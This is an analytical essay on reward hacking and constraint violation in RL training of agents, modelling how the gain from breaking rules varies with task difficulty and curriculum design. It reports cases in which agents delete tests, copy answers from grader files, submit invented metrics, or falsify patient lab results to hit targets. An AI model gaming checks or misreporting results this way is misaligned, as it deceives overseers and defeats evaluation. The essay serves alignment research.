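# Whether pressure to violate constraints rises with task difficulty in reinforcement learning curricula

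## The claim and the ideas it rests on

In reinforcement learning, a language model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and an update makes the behaviour in high-scoring attempts more likely. Developers use this method to build agents, which are models that run commands, edit files and work through a job over many steps. The jobs come with rules, such as a spending limit or a list of files to leave alone, but the score often doesn't depend on whether the agent follows them. One claim about this kind of training is that an agent gains most from breaking such rules on tasks it can solve only some of the time. Developers tend to favour those tasks because models learn fastest from them, so, according to the claim, they tend to train agents on the tasks where breaking a rule raises the score most.

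### One agent, three bugs

Suppose a developer is training a coding agent to fix bugs. Each task is a repository (a project's code files) with a bug and tests that fail because of it. The agent receives a reward of 1 if every test passes when it stops, and 0 otherwise. Its instructions forbid it to edit the test files, but the files are writable and the grader runs whatever tests it finds, so an agent that deletes the failing tests also receives 1.

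The agent is given three bugs to fix. The easy one is a misspelled variable name, which it fixes in 98 of 100 attempts, so tampering with the tests could add at most two successes. The borderline one is a timing error, which it fixes in about 50 of 100 attempts, so tampering would turn about 50 failures into rewards. The unfixable one is in a numerical method that the agent does not understand. It never fixes this bug, so any reward it gets on that task comes from tampering.

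The set-up is close to real practice. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people in the industry for a newsletter of the research organisation Epoch AI, describe a typical coding task as a repository with a failing test suite and a grader that runs the tests. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) gave coding agents full write access to the tests, instructed them "DO NOT MODIFY THE TESTS", and counted how often they cheated. It tested finished models, not models in training.

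Training of this sort is outcome-based, meaning it rewards the checked result and not how the model reached it. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes the standard form, which DeepSeek used to train a reasoning model. The developers checked final answers to mathematics problems by rule, ran code against predefined test cases, and added a reward for putting the reasoning inside the right tags. In this setting, a constraint is an instruction that limits how the agent may do the task but earns no reward of its own when followed, such as the ban on editing tests. If the developer penalized every edit, or restored the original tests before grading, editing them would no longer be a way to earn reward, and most of the problem would go away.

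A rollout is one complete attempt at a task. GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), a widely used training method, takes several rollouts of the same task and scores each against the others. A task's pass rate is the share of rollouts that earn the reward. Where cheating is possible, the raw pass rate counts every rewarded rollout, while the compliant pass rate is calculated only from rollouts that kept the rule. A trainer who sees only rewards can calculate only the raw pass rate. Suppose that in 100 rollouts on the borderline bug, 20 edit the tests and pass, while the other 80 keep the rule and half of them pass. The raw pass rate is 60 percent and the compliant pass rate is 50 percent. On the unfixable bug, ten successful edits in 100 rollouts give a raw pass rate of 10 percent and a compliant pass rate of zero. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) reports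 compliant pass rates for a set of text games under the name "hack-free win rate".

Someone also has to decide which bugs the agent trains on, how often and in what order. That rule is the curriculum.

### Breaking a rule and gaming a reward

A violation is an action that breaks a constraint, whether or not the task then succeeds. Reward hacking is getting the reward without doing what the task's designer intended. Deleting a failing test when told not to is both, so the two are easy to confuse.

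Violating a constraint and faking success can each happen without the other. Suppose an agent that is forbidden to edit test files adds a few lines to one to print intermediate values, spots a timing error in the output, and repairs it properly. It has broken the rule, but it has earned its reward by fixing the bug. Spending limits produce many cases like this. *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (2026) draws on scenarios with budget limits, prohibited tools and safety rules, and an agent that plans a workable trip but exceeds the stated budget has violated a constraint without faking anything.

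*ImpossibleBench* gives an example of reward hacking without a violation. Zhong and colleagues altered test suites to contradict the written specification; one altered test requires a function for recognising prime numbers to reject 7. An agent can pass that test by adding a line that returns "false" whenever the input is 7. This is cheating, but whether it counts as a violation depends on the prompt. The loosest wording they tried forbids only changes to the tests, which the agent has not made. The strictest also forbids tailoring code to the tests, so the added line breaks a stated rule.

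Most experiments relevant to the claim measure reward hacking, and many don't explicitly prohibit anything. Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, used a system prompt that asks the agent to complete the task and does not mention exploits or oversight. In one episode, the OpenAI model o3 had to extract certain identifiers from a large log file, which takes about eight steps when done honestly. It listed the folder, found a file of the grader's metadata that contained the answers, and copied them in two steps. Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Countdown-Code*, trained models on arithmetic puzzles with an editable test file and introduced explicit bans only later, as a possible remedy. They count a rollout as hacking when it passes the tests without solving the puzzle. A model that rewrites the tests and also solves the puzzle is therefore not counted, although it would have violated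 a ban on edits if there had been one. NIST, the US standards agency, likewise does not limit cheating to breaches of explicit rules, since an evaluation fails whenever the model defeats the evaluator's intent.

That is a sensible way to protect a benchmark, but an experiment without a stated rule cannot show that agents override instructions more often as honest work gets harder. It can show only that they take more shortcuts, and some agents may not have seen the shortcut as off limits. Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem in *Breaking Bad*, with a business task in which the agent could open a competitor's finished work. The instructions were ambiguous about whether this was allowed, and the model's reasoning gave no clear sign that it thought the act was wrong.

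*A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) studies actual violations. Its 40 scenarios pair explicit ethical, legal or safety constraints with a performance target. In one, an agent recruiting for a clinical trial must invite at least 50 patients a day, all of whom must meet the medical criteria. The database holds 55 patients, of whom 30 qualify. One model overwrote the laboratory results of the other 25. Each scenario has two wordings, one that orders the agent to reach the target and one that only makes the target attractive, while the files and tools stay the same. The pairs therefore isolate the effect of wording, not of difficulty.

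### Hard for whom?

"Difficulty" needs defining as much as "hacking" does. In the claim it means difficulty for a particular model at a particular moment, measured by the model's pass rate. *SPEED-RL* (Zhang, Mei and colleagues, 2025) points out that a pass rate depends on both the prompt and the model. The borderline bug may become easy after another week of training, and a smaller model may be unable to fix it at any point in training.

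People also call a task hard because it is long, would take a skilled person a day, or has a short time limit. Such tasks often have a low pass rate, but not always. For example, an agent may rename a function across four hundred files without error every time, while a one-line logic puzzle can be at the limit of its ability.

Experimenters mostly use these looser measures. Thaman made hard versions of tasks by increasing the legitimate work (up to ten times the data), adding decoys and tightening limits on time and memory. Roth and colleagues gave players fewer guesses in the word game Wordle, more disks in the Tower of Hanoi and more initial shuffles in a sliding-tile puzzle. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) sorts 89 tasks by the average time models took to solve them legitimately. Tasks that took up to five minutes are easy, those that took five to fifteen are medium, and those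 that took longer or that no model solved are hard.

None of these scales shows where the pass rate crosses one half or reaches zero. Over five levels of the Tower of Hanoi, one model might go from certain success to occasional failure and another to certain failure. A category that includes both slow tasks and never-solved ones groups bugs the agent sometimes fixes with bugs it never fixes, and the dispute is about how those two differ. A finding that agents cheat more on harder tasks is therefore equally compatible with cheating that peaks at middle difficulty and cheating that rises steadily up to the hardest tasks.

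### The argument in four premises

With the terms fixed, the claim runs as follows.

1. Where honest success is uncertain, breaking a constraint can raise the expected reward.
2. That gain is greatest at the edge of the model's ability, on tasks it solves sometimes but not reliably, typically about half the time.
3. Curricula tuned for learning signal, meaning how much a task can change the model in one update, concentrate training on those edge-of-ability tasks.
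4. Training strengthens whatever behaviour raised the reward.

Therefore curricula tuned for learning signal maximize the conflict between an agent's constraints and its reward.

The clearest published statement of the idea is *we need to rl less*, a post on the forum LessWrong. It argues that a model working at the limit of its ability has no capacity to spare for anything but the score, so training it on tasks that hard forces it to cheat. The post recommends easier curricula. It builds on *Simulated Users & Sad AIs*, in which the blogger 1a3orn offers several admittedly speculative guesses about why models cheat.

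Premise 1 is hard to deny if the violation works and goes unpunished. On the borderline bug, an agent that edits the tests has an expected reward of 1, compared with 0.5 for one that keeps the rule. 1a3orn adds that an agent that has run out of honest ideas could stop and report that it is stuck. But if the task's designer gave no reward for such a report, training can never reinforce it, and the agent can only get reward by carrying on.

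Premise 2 is the weakest part of the argument. Editing the tests works equally well on the unfixable bug and the borderline one, but an honest attempt at the unfixable bug earns no reward, so the gain from cheating is larger there. The gain would peak at intermediate difficulty only for a violation that makes the task easier but still leaves the agent to solve it, such as exceeding a limit of ten documentation searches. Twenty more searches may well be enough to fix the borderline bug, but they won't help if the agent wouldn't understand the relevant page.

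Theory supports premise 3, and practice supports it more loosely. GRPO compares the rewards of different rollouts of the same task, so the model learns nothing from a task if every rollout gets the same reward. *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning* (2026) summarizes earlier theoretical work as finding that the learning signal is strongest at intermediate success rates. *Self-Evolving Curriculum for LLM Reasoning* (2025) shows mathematically that one common measure of the signal is highest at a success rate of exactly 0.5. The buyers and builders whom Barber and Denain interviewed use a wider and lower range. Several want a pass rate of at least 2 or 3 percent, or at least one success in 64 or 128 rollouts, and one suggested discarding a task once the model passes it about 70 percent of the time.

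"The edge" has two meanings in this debate. For 1a3orn it is a task the model will probably fail in one try but pass within 64, which can mean a pass rate below 2 percent. The remedy in *we need to rl less* is to train on tasks that models pass in about four tries, or roughly 25 percent of the time. If the gain from violating peaks near a pass rate of one half, that remedy moves training towards the peak. The remedy makes sense only if the gain is even larger at the lowest pass rates, which is a different claim from premise 2.

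Premise 4 describes how reinforcement learning works, provided that the behaviour already occurs in some rollouts, since an update cannot make it more common otherwise. If rollouts that tamper with the tests pass more often than the rest, training makes tampering more frequent, along with whatever else those rollouts share, even if nobody intends it. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) calls this growth of traits that the reward does not target "trait hitchhiking" and models it with the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how a trait's average changes under selection.

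The word "maximize" in the conclusion is justified only if the gain from violating constraints and the learning signal peak at about the same task difficulty. If they don't, a weaker conclusion still holds, that a curriculum that drops easy tasks puts more pressure on the agent to violate its constraints than one that keeps those tasks.

### The rival view

The main rival claim is that the conflict keeps rising as honest success becomes less likely, and is worst on impossible tasks, rather than peaking at the edge. The simple subtraction above points to this, and so does the design of *ImpossibleBench*, in which the tests contradict the specification, so an agent cannot pass honestly.

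Others reach the same view by considering the model's internal states. 1a3orn cites work by Anthropic in which repeated failure on a seemingly impossible task activates an internal state resembling desperation, which makes cheating more likely. Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues look for a related state, a representation of the task going badly, that builds up over the turns before a model cheats. Another argument concerns competition during training. Correct rollouts are rarer on difficult prompts, and *SimHack* (2026) suggests that they therefore compete less with any hack the model has already discovered.

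Impossible tasks also occur in practice. *Simulated Users & Sad AIs* cites Epoch AI's finding of errors in about a third of the official solutions to FrontierMath, its own carefully reviewed set of mathematics problems. A model trained on the affected problems could have earned the reward only by getting around the grader.

The two views agree that the easy bug creates little pressure to violate constraints, because the agent has almost nothing to gain, but they disagree about whether the borderline bug or the unfixable one is worse. If the borderline bug is worse, a developer who wants fewer violations has to give up some of the tasks that teach the most. If the unfixable bug is worse, the developer can remove it and lose little, since an agent that never solves it honestly learns nothing useful from it. But the developer has to recognise it first, and with ten successful edits in every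 hundred rollouts, it looks like a hard task that the agent is just beginning to solve.

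## What breaking a constraint gains at each level of difficulty

Whether the borderline bug or the unfixable one puts more pressure on an agent depends on how much breaking the constraint raises its chance of success. If p is the compliant pass rate on a task and q is the success rate of attempts that break the constraint, the gain from violating is g = q − p. Premise 1 holds wherever g is above zero, and premise 2 holds if g is largest on tasks the model solves about half the time. Harder tasks have a lower p by definition, so g rises with difficulty if q stays constant, but it may peak and then shrink if q falls too.

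### Violations that replace the work

A bypassing violation earns the reward without solving the task. Deleting a failing test works as well on a hard bug as on an easy one, so q hardly depends on difficulty. Suppose the violation works 95% of the time (q = 0.95). On a task with p = 0.95, the agent gains nothing by cheating. At p = 0.50 it gains 0.45, at p = 0.05 it gains 0.90, and on an impossible task it gains 0.95. The gain rises steadily as p falls, with no special change at p = 0.50. For violations of this kind, premise 2 is false and the rival view is right.

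For the simplest bypasses, q does seem to be this flat. Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, trained models on mathematics problems with the correct answer planted in the prompt, and the reward reached nearly 1.0 within a few training steps. When they disguised the answer as a sum to work out first, writing 12 as 3 × 3 + 3, learning took longer, but the reward still ended close to 1.0 even with three such steps. With an average that high, there can't be many hard problems on which cheating fails. Thaman's harder task versions meet the same condition, because the available exploits stayed the same while the median honest solution grew from 12 tool calls to 23.

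A less reliable bypass gains less, but the gain still rises with difficulty. Suppose an agent looks for a leaked answer, finds it 30 percent of the time, and otherwise does the task honestly. If its honest success rate is p, its overall success rate is 0.3 + 0.7p. The gain is 0.3(1 − p), which is largest on impossible tasks, where p = 0.

Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, tested the comparison between q and p almost directly. In one of their set-ups, a small model judges whether a Python function has a bug. The verdict "correct" always earns a reward b, because the grader does not check it. The verdict "buggy" earns a reward r only if the model also supplies an input on which the function fails. On a buggy function, "correct" is therefore a bluff that always succeeds, and if the two rewards were equal, an honest attempt could never earn more on average. They therefore set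 r higher than b. An honest attempt succeeds with probability p and earns pr on average, so training should preserve honesty when pr is greater than b.

In seven conditions, covering logic puzzles, code and school mathematics, no run ended with the model bluffing habitually if the reward for an honest verdict, multiplied by the model's success rate, exceeded the reward for bluffing. Runs below that threshold collapsed into bluffing unless the model's success rate rose fast enough during training. The honest verdict must earn 1.3 times the bluff's reward for a model that succeeds 77 percent of the time, about 1.5 times at 66 percent, and twenty times at 5 percent. The models started with success rates between 66 and 86 percent, so the experiment confirms the comparison but doesn't test the hard tasks on which the two views disagree. No one had told the models not to bluff, so this was reward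 hacking rather than a constraint violation, but the same calculation applies.

### Violations that only make the task easier

Exceeding a limit on documentation searches is different, because the agent still has to fix the bug. A simple model from the theory of school examinations can describe its chance of success. The model gives each candidate an ability a and each question a difficulty d, and sets the chance of a correct answer at σ(a − d), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). The chance is 50 percent when ability equals difficulty, and 73 percent when ability is one unit, called a logit, higher.

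Suppose obeying the constraint adds c logits to the task's difficulty. An agent then succeeds with probability q = σ(a − d) if it breaks the constraint and p = σ(a − d − c) if it obeys.

As the task gets harder, the compliant success rate p and the violating success rate q both fall. On this curve a success rate s falls at a speed of s(1 − s), which is greatest at one half. The gap between the rates therefore widens on easy tasks, where p is closer to one half, and narrows on hard tasks, where q is closer. The gain peaks where the two rates fall equally fast, which is when q = 1 − p, at d = a − c/2. With c = 2, the peak gain is 0.46, where violators succeed 73 percent of the time and compliant attempts succeed 27 percent of the time. The gain is 0.04 at p = 0.95, 0.38 at p = 0.50 and 0.23 at p = 0.05. An easing violation therefore behaves roughly as premise 2 requires, with a peak a little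 on the hard side of the middle.

*Agent Psychometrics* (Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues, 2026) provides a precedent for adding a fixed term like c. It fits the logistic model to coding agents' results on four benchmarks, treating each agent's ability as the sum of a part for the language model and a part for its scaffold, meaning the tools and prompts around it. A rule that takes away a tool in effect makes the scaffold worse.

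Typical values of c seem to be below 2. *GIM* (Patel, Rezende and McClain, 2026) measured several model families at different thinking budgets and found a difference of about 0.6 to 0.9 logits between the lowest and highest settings. Its scores allow partial credit, so these logits are only roughly comparable to c. If an agent ignored a rule limiting it to the lowest setting, its gain in success probability would peak at 0.15 to 0.22. *ComplexIF* (2026), a benchmark of instructions with several requirements, found a similar effect. The average share of models that solve a task is 33.5 percent with one constraint, 21.7 percent with two and 13.7 percent with three, or about 0.6 logits for each constraint added.

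*SWE-Gate* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides the best available check on the shape of the curve. It contains 303 bug-fixing tasks, each with an extra requirement taken from real code reviews, such as that an error message must name the unsupported data type. Separate tests check the bug fix and the requirement. Four models attempted every task, once with the requirement in the instructions and once without it. The second column below approximates q and the third approximates p.

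| Model | Fixes the bug, requirement not mentioned | Fixes the bug and meets the stated requirement | Gap in points | Gap in logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 75.6% | 52.8% | 22.8 | 1.0 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 71.6% | 39.6% | 32.0 | 1.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 70.0% | 42.9% | 27.1 | 1.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 15.8% | 4.3% | 11.5 | 1.4 |

The gap varies almost threefold in points but stays between 1.0 and 1.4 in logits, as it would if c were roughly constant. In points, it is widest for GPT-5.4-mini, whose two rates average closest to one half, and narrowest for the weakest model. These results compare models of different ability on the same tasks, but in the logistic model this is equivalent to varying difficulty, because only the difference between ability and difficulty matters. The gaps probably overstate g, because some agents ignored the requirement after being told of it, and their patches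 count as failures in the third column. Four models is also a small sample.

### When the violation gets harder too

Some violations, such as faking a convincing result, fall between the two cases. They bypass most of the task but become harder as the task does. An agent can invent a plausible accuracy figure for a simple classifier more easily than a plausible set of outputs for a long simulation.

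Suppose that each time added difficulty lowers the log-odds of an honest attempt passing by one logit, it lowers those of a violation by half a logit, and that q is 0.88 where p is 0.50, as in the easing example. The gain now peaks at 0.61, on tasks with a compliant pass rate of about 11 percent. The table compares the three cases.

| Compliant pass rate | Gain from bypassing (q = 0.95) | Gain from easing (c = 2) | Gain when q falls half as fast |
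|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| 0.27 | 0.68 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.23 | 0.58 |
| 0.001 | 0.95 | 0.01 | 0.19 |

A grader can ensure that breaking a constraint gains almost nothing at any difficulty. In Thaman's longer tasks, each step uses files from the previous step, and the grader recomputes those files. A forged file passes only if it matches the correct result, so forging one is about as hard as doing the work.

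The gain can also keep rising over the whole range of difficulty that an experimenter tries. In one of the games that Roth and colleagues modified, the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks between pegs without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. They planted a bug that allows this move. With three disks, an honest solution takes at least 7 moves and a cheating one 5. With seven disks, the numbers are 127 and 13. The agent still has to plan its moves, so this is an easing violation, but c grows with the number of disks.

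The logistic model's biggest simplification is its assumption that c is constant. It also assumes that a stronger model has a better chance on every task. *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) describes an extension that drops the second assumption by adding a term for each pairing of model and task. Surely c also varies with the pairing.

Measuring g from an agent's own attempts can underestimate it if the agent tends to break the constraint when it is failing. Suppose the agent can honestly fix the borderline bug in 50 of 100 attempts, but edits the tests in 20 of the attempts that are going badly. The 80 compliant attempts include all 50 honest successes, so the measured compliant pass rate is 62.5 percent and the measured gain is 0.375, while the true gain is 0.5.

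### Sorting actual rules

If the task is to write an equation solver and a forbidden library contains one, importing it bypasses the work. If the library saves just a few lines of code, the violation only eases the task, and c may be close to zero. Some constraints help the agent succeed. *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026) reports that requiring XML formatting raised GPT-4o-mini's success rate on programming problems from 78.1 to 82.0 percent, so an agent that ignored that instruction would have lowered its chances.

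Skipping a required check, such as a full set of tests before submission, saves the agent effort but cannot make the code better. Running the tests would have caught some mistakes, so g is zero or slightly negative on every task. The gain can be different if the agent skips the work that a check should have verified. In one of Thaman's tasks, the agent has to train a classifier, evaluate it and report the scores. DeepSeek-R1-Zero read the script that validates submissions, worked out that it only checks for three numbers and a model file, and handed in invented numbers and an empty file. This bypass would have worked equally well however hard the classifier was to train.

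Reading a leaked solution is a bypass if the leak is the final answer. Roth and colleagues found that models which opened a planted solution file reliably won more often. Some planted bugs also helped, but others did not, partly because the models could not turn them into a win. Reading a leaked outline of a method is closer to an easing violation, since the agent has to understand the outline and carry it out.

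Budget limits are the clearest easing case. In *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints*, Lamb, Golinski and colleagues (2026) trained agents on everyday tasks in simulated apps, with a budget for steps, tokens or calls written into the prompt. When they rewarded only task success, the agents' use of these resources followed task difficulty and hardly changed with the stated budget. Among agents trained to heed the budget, those that used more generally succeeded more, so exceeding the budget can help an agent succeed. Those agents also learned to get more out of each step. With ten steps allowed, they made about 1.9 calls per step, compared with about one for agents trained on success alone. Practice at working within a limit therefore shrinks c.

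The gain from exceeding a time limit depends heavily on the model. *ScienceIDE* (2026) tracks how many scientific coding tasks various agents had completed at each point in an hour. Between the twentieth minute and the sixtieth, OpenAI's Astra gained 2.0 percentage points and the Chinese model Qwen3.8 Max gained 30.2. These figures roughly estimate what each agent would gain by ignoring a 20-minute limit, but they are probably too high, since an agent that knew of the limit might have worked faster. On the hardest tasks, extra resources stop helping, because more rounds of checking cannot supply an idea the model never had. *CP-Agent* (2026) gave a model tools for checking its answers to programming-contest problems, and the model's results on the hardest group did not change.

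### Effort saved on easy tasks

Even on an easy task, a model can have a reason to cheat, because cheating can be quicker than solving the task honestly. The o3 run that copied its answers from the grader's file saved about six steps, though it might well have succeeded honestly. Wang and colleagues use this kind of saving to detect cheating. They cut a model's reasoning short and force it to answer, and a model that is exploiting a loophole can often earn the reward after a small fraction of its reasoning.

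Under a pure outcome reward, saving those six steps gains the agent nothing, because it receives 1 either way. The savings matter only if the reward or the set-up penalizes effort, as many do. Lamb and colleagues note that the developers of some frontier models subtract a penalty for long outputs, and a time limit has a similar effect when it turns slow successes into failures. If each step reduces the reward by 0.01, saving six steps adds 0.06 to the gain from breaking the constraint, which is more than the entire 0.04 gain on an easy task in the easing example.

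That gives premise 1 some support on tasks the model always solves, but it does little to support premise 2. Honest work usually grows with difficulty while a bypass stays short, so bypassing saves the most effort on hard tasks, which further supports the rival view. A penalty on effort has the opposite effect for spending limits. Breaking a spending limit means using more effort, so the penalty lowers the gain and can make it negative on easy tasks.

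### Agents that do not respond to the gain

A more basic objection is that g may be unrelated to what an agent does. A model firmly disposed to obey constraints would not tamper with the tests even at g = 0.95, and a careless model might break rules even when it gains nothing.

Models' behavior does not always follow what they stand to gain. *Compact Constraint Encoding for LLM Code Generation* (2026) reports that models broke a ban on Python's urllib.parse, a standard tool for handling web addresses, every time, and attributes this to their habit of writing code the usual way. In *Thinking Hard, Not Smart* (2026), reasoning models took exams whose questions were worth different numbers of points, but put almost the same effort into a question whatever it was worth. Roth and colleagues found that threatening to replace a model if it lost had little effect on how often it cheated, and that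 two of the five models cheated less under this threat. In *BAITBENCH* (2026), which plants shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, agents cheated least on the task whose data contained no genuine signal, although the shortcuts also differed between tasks.

These results are evidence against using g to predict how a finished model will behave. They do not bear on premises 1 and 2, which concern how much reward a violation adds. Points mentioned in a prompt are only text the model reads, whereas reward in training changes its weights, whether or not the model is aware of what it could gain. The model's disposition to violate constraints still matters, because training can reinforce only violations that already occur. A habit like the one with urllib.parse produces such violations, so training can reinforce them even when the gain is small.

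### Where premise 2 is true

Premise 2 is true for constraints that make a task moderately harder and that, when broken, still leave the agent with most of the work: limits on searches, steps or time, bans on convenient tools, and requirements that add to what a solution must do. It is false for editable tests, leaked answers and claims that nobody checks. In the logistic model, the transition between these cases depends on the size of c. The gain peaks at a compliant pass rate of 38 percent when c = 1, 27 percent when c = 2, 12 percent when c = 4 and 5 percent when c = 6. By c = 6, the violation is hard to distinguish from a bypass over the range of tasks that developers use.

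The peak also rises as it moves, from 0.24 at c = 1 to 0.91 at c = 6. The premise is therefore most accurate for the constraints that offer the least gain when broken. Edge-of-ability tasks are still not safe, because at a compliant pass rate of one half the gain is close to 0.4 in all three columns of the table above. The columns differ more on harder tasks.

A trainer with only the raw pass rate would have trouble finding the peak, because at the peak for c = 2 that rate is 27 percent if no attempt breaks the rule and 73 percent if every attempt does.

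## How curricula select tasks by pass rate, and what they do with tasks that can be cheated

Developers usually have only the raw pass rate, so they build their curricula on it. According to premise 3, a curriculum tuned for learning signal will favour tasks that the model passes about half the time. The algebraic argument for this does not depend on how the model earned its reward.

### Why the signal peaks at one half

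Let P be the raw pass rate of a task. A rollout earns 1 with probability P and 0 otherwise, so the average reward is P. A passing rollout lies 1 − P above the average, and a failing one lies P below it. Squaring these distances and weighting each by its probability gives the variance:

P(1 − P)² + (1 − P)P² = P(1 − P)

This variance equals 1/4 − (P − 1/2)². It peaks at 0.25 when P is one half and falls to zero when P is 0 or 1. The peak is broad, so at P = 0.2 the variance is still 64 percent of its maximum.

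GRPO calculates each rollout's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from the rollout's reward and dividing the difference by the group's standard deviation. The advantage sets how strongly the update makes that rollout more or less likely. In a group of 16 with eight passes, each pass has an advantage of +1 and each failure −1. If all 16 pass or all 16 fail, every advantage is zero, which is why the model learns nothing from such groups.

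*F-GRPO* (Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues, 2026) gives the chance that a group of G rollouts has mixed rewards as 1 − P^G − (1 − P)^G, where P is the pass rate. With groups of 16, that chance is at least 97 percent for any pass rate between 0.2 and 0.8, but it falls to 56 percent at a pass rate of 0.05 and 15 percent at 0.01.

*Goldilocks RL* (Mahrooghi, Lotfi and Abbe, 2026) splits the size of a GRPO update on one task into two factors. One is the standard deviation of the reward, √(P(1 − P)), where P is the pass rate. The other is the distance between the average direction of change that makes successful rollouts more likely and the average direction that makes failed ones more likely. This distance varies from task to task, so the formula does not prove that tasks with a pass rate of one half teach the most, and the paper presents it only as a simplified intuition. But it does show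 that a task teaches whatever separates the rollouts that passed from those that failed. In the opening example, that may be a better grasp of the timing error for the borderline bug, but for the unfixable bug it can only be tampering with the tests.

### Three selection methods

The simplest method discards any task on which every rollout got the same reward, because that group of rollouts contributes nothing to training. *DAPO* (2025), a training recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, calls this dynamic sampling. It runs 16 rollouts on each task and keeps drawing tasks until the batch is full of groups with mixed rewards. *DAPO* introduced this step because the model mastered more tasks as training went on, which left fewer useful groups in each batch. Dynamic sampling was the last in a series of changes to a GRPO run on a 32-billion-parameter model, and when it was added, the score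 on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, rose from 42 to 50 percent.

Other papers report mixed results for dynamic sampling. *Solvent* (2026), which trains a model to plan the synthesis of molecules, reports 53.4 percent validation success with dynamic sampling and 48.3 percent without. In *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025), accuracy peaked around step 75, after which the run with dynamic sampling did worse than the run without it.

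Dynamic sampling discards groups whose rollouts all receive the same reward. These groups contribute nothing under plain GRPO either, so discarding them changes how many useful groups an update contains but not which kinds of task they come from. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) objects that the method biases training toward a narrow band of problems of middling difficulty, but with 16 rollouts the band is wide, and plain GRPO has the same one. For example, in *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026), a difficulty filter flagged the same 218 prompts, about 21 percent of the set, under all five random seeds. By the paper's estimate, removing them would lose only 5 percent of the usable training signal, because the model never solved 83 percent of them and GRPO would have ignored those anyway.

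*Self-Evolving Curriculum for LLM Reasoning* describes a method that chooses among categories of task, such as difficulty levels. It scores each category by its mean absolute advantage. For a pass-or-fail reward, this equals 2√(P(1 − P)), where P is the pass rate, so the score is 1 at a pass rate of 50 percent and 0.6 at 10 or 90 percent. After every update, the trainer blends the latest score into a running average for each category, and categories with higher averages are more likely to supply the next tasks. In the experiments, the method began with easier problems and moved to harder ones as the model improved.

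The gains over random selection were clearest for a 3-billion-parameter model on puzzles harder than any it had trained on. Its accuracy rose from 47.9 to 54.2 percent on the arithmetic game Countdown and from 28.5 to 34.5 percent on zebra puzzles, a type of logic puzzle. A 7-billion-parameter model improved on zebra puzzles but scored one or two points lower on Countdown and on a set of pattern puzzles. Both models improved on the AIME by only about one problem in 30.

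*Goldilocks RL* selects individual tasks before the model has attempted them. A small second model, the Selector, predicts the standard deviation of the rewards the main model would get on a question. The trainer draws eight candidate questions at random and usually takes the one with the highest prediction, but one time in five it picks at random so that the Selector also learns about questions whose predictions are too low. The main model then attempts the chosen question 16 times, and the Selector trains on the result.

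Mahrooghi and colleagues tested this on five models of up to 7 billion parameters, using a pool of more than 3 million mathematics problems. Final accuracy was 2.7 to 4.3 percentage points higher than with plain GRPO, and the models reached GRPO's final accuracy in 28 to 64 percent fewer steps. On a smaller dataset, the reduction in steps was as high as 78 percent, although another method that tracks the model's record on each question did better for the largest model.

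A competing selector, which predicts the pass rate and aims for a target, kept the average reward closer to one half. It still produced more uniform groups, which is possible because an average of one half can come from a mix of very easy and very hard questions. On the large pool, it finished below plain GRPO for four of the five models. Of these methods, *Goldilocks RL* fits premise 3 most closely, because taking the best of eight candidates concentrates training on questions with pass rates near one half.

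### Where the edge is in experiments

Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) provide the most controlled evidence for training at the edge of a model's ability, in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*. They trained small models from scratch on arithmetic word problems that take 2 to 10 operations, then ran GRPO on 200,000 problems from one of four difficulty ranges. They measured ability by counting the problems a model solved at least once in 128 attempts.

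Training on problems of 11 to 14 operations, just beyond what the models had learned, raised that measure by up to 42 percent. Training on any of the ranges made the models more reliable on problems of 2 to 10 operations but did not extend what they could solve there.

The edge in this experiment consists of problems that the model usually fails but sometimes solves when given many attempts, rather than those it solves half the time. Zhang and colleagues recommend choosing training tasks by this criterion, which is close to 1a3orn's sense of the edge. A bypassing violation also gains far more on these problems than at a pass rate of one half.

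Training can stay near the edge of a model's ability without deliberate task selection. In *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics*, Huang, Wen and colleagues (2026) analysed a simplified transformer, the type of network behind language models, and ran experiments on multiplying numbers of different lengths. When they mixed lengths with no large gaps between them, the model learned the easy problems first, which made slightly harder ones learnable. With large gaps, progress stalled for long periods and then jumped. A developer who draws tasks at random from a broad pool therefore still trains mostly on tasks at the edge of the model's ability, because those are the tasks that produce updates.

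### What developers filter in practice

Developers commonly remove tasks with very high or very low pass rates, but their lower limits differ. *Efficient Agentic Reasoning Through Self-Regulated Simulative Planning* (2026) runs each question 16 times on the model before reinforcement learning and keeps those with between 1 and 15 successes. It filters them again during training, using newer versions of the model. *QUBRIC* (2026), which trains on open-ended questions that a model grades against written criteria, keeps questions with pass rates of 20 to 50 percent. *AgentOmnia* (2026) samples evenly across pass rates from 0 to 80 percent, so its set includes tasks that the starting model never solved. The lower limits that Barber and Denain heard from the industry, a few percent or less, fall between those of *AgentOmnia* and *QUBRIC*.

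The exact limits of the pass-rate band may matter little for performance. In *QUBRIC*, removing the filter entirely lowered the model's score on a set of hard prompts by 6.8 points, a larger effect than moving the band had. Of the bands tested, 10 to 30 percent did worst, but it also left less than half as many examples as the standard band.

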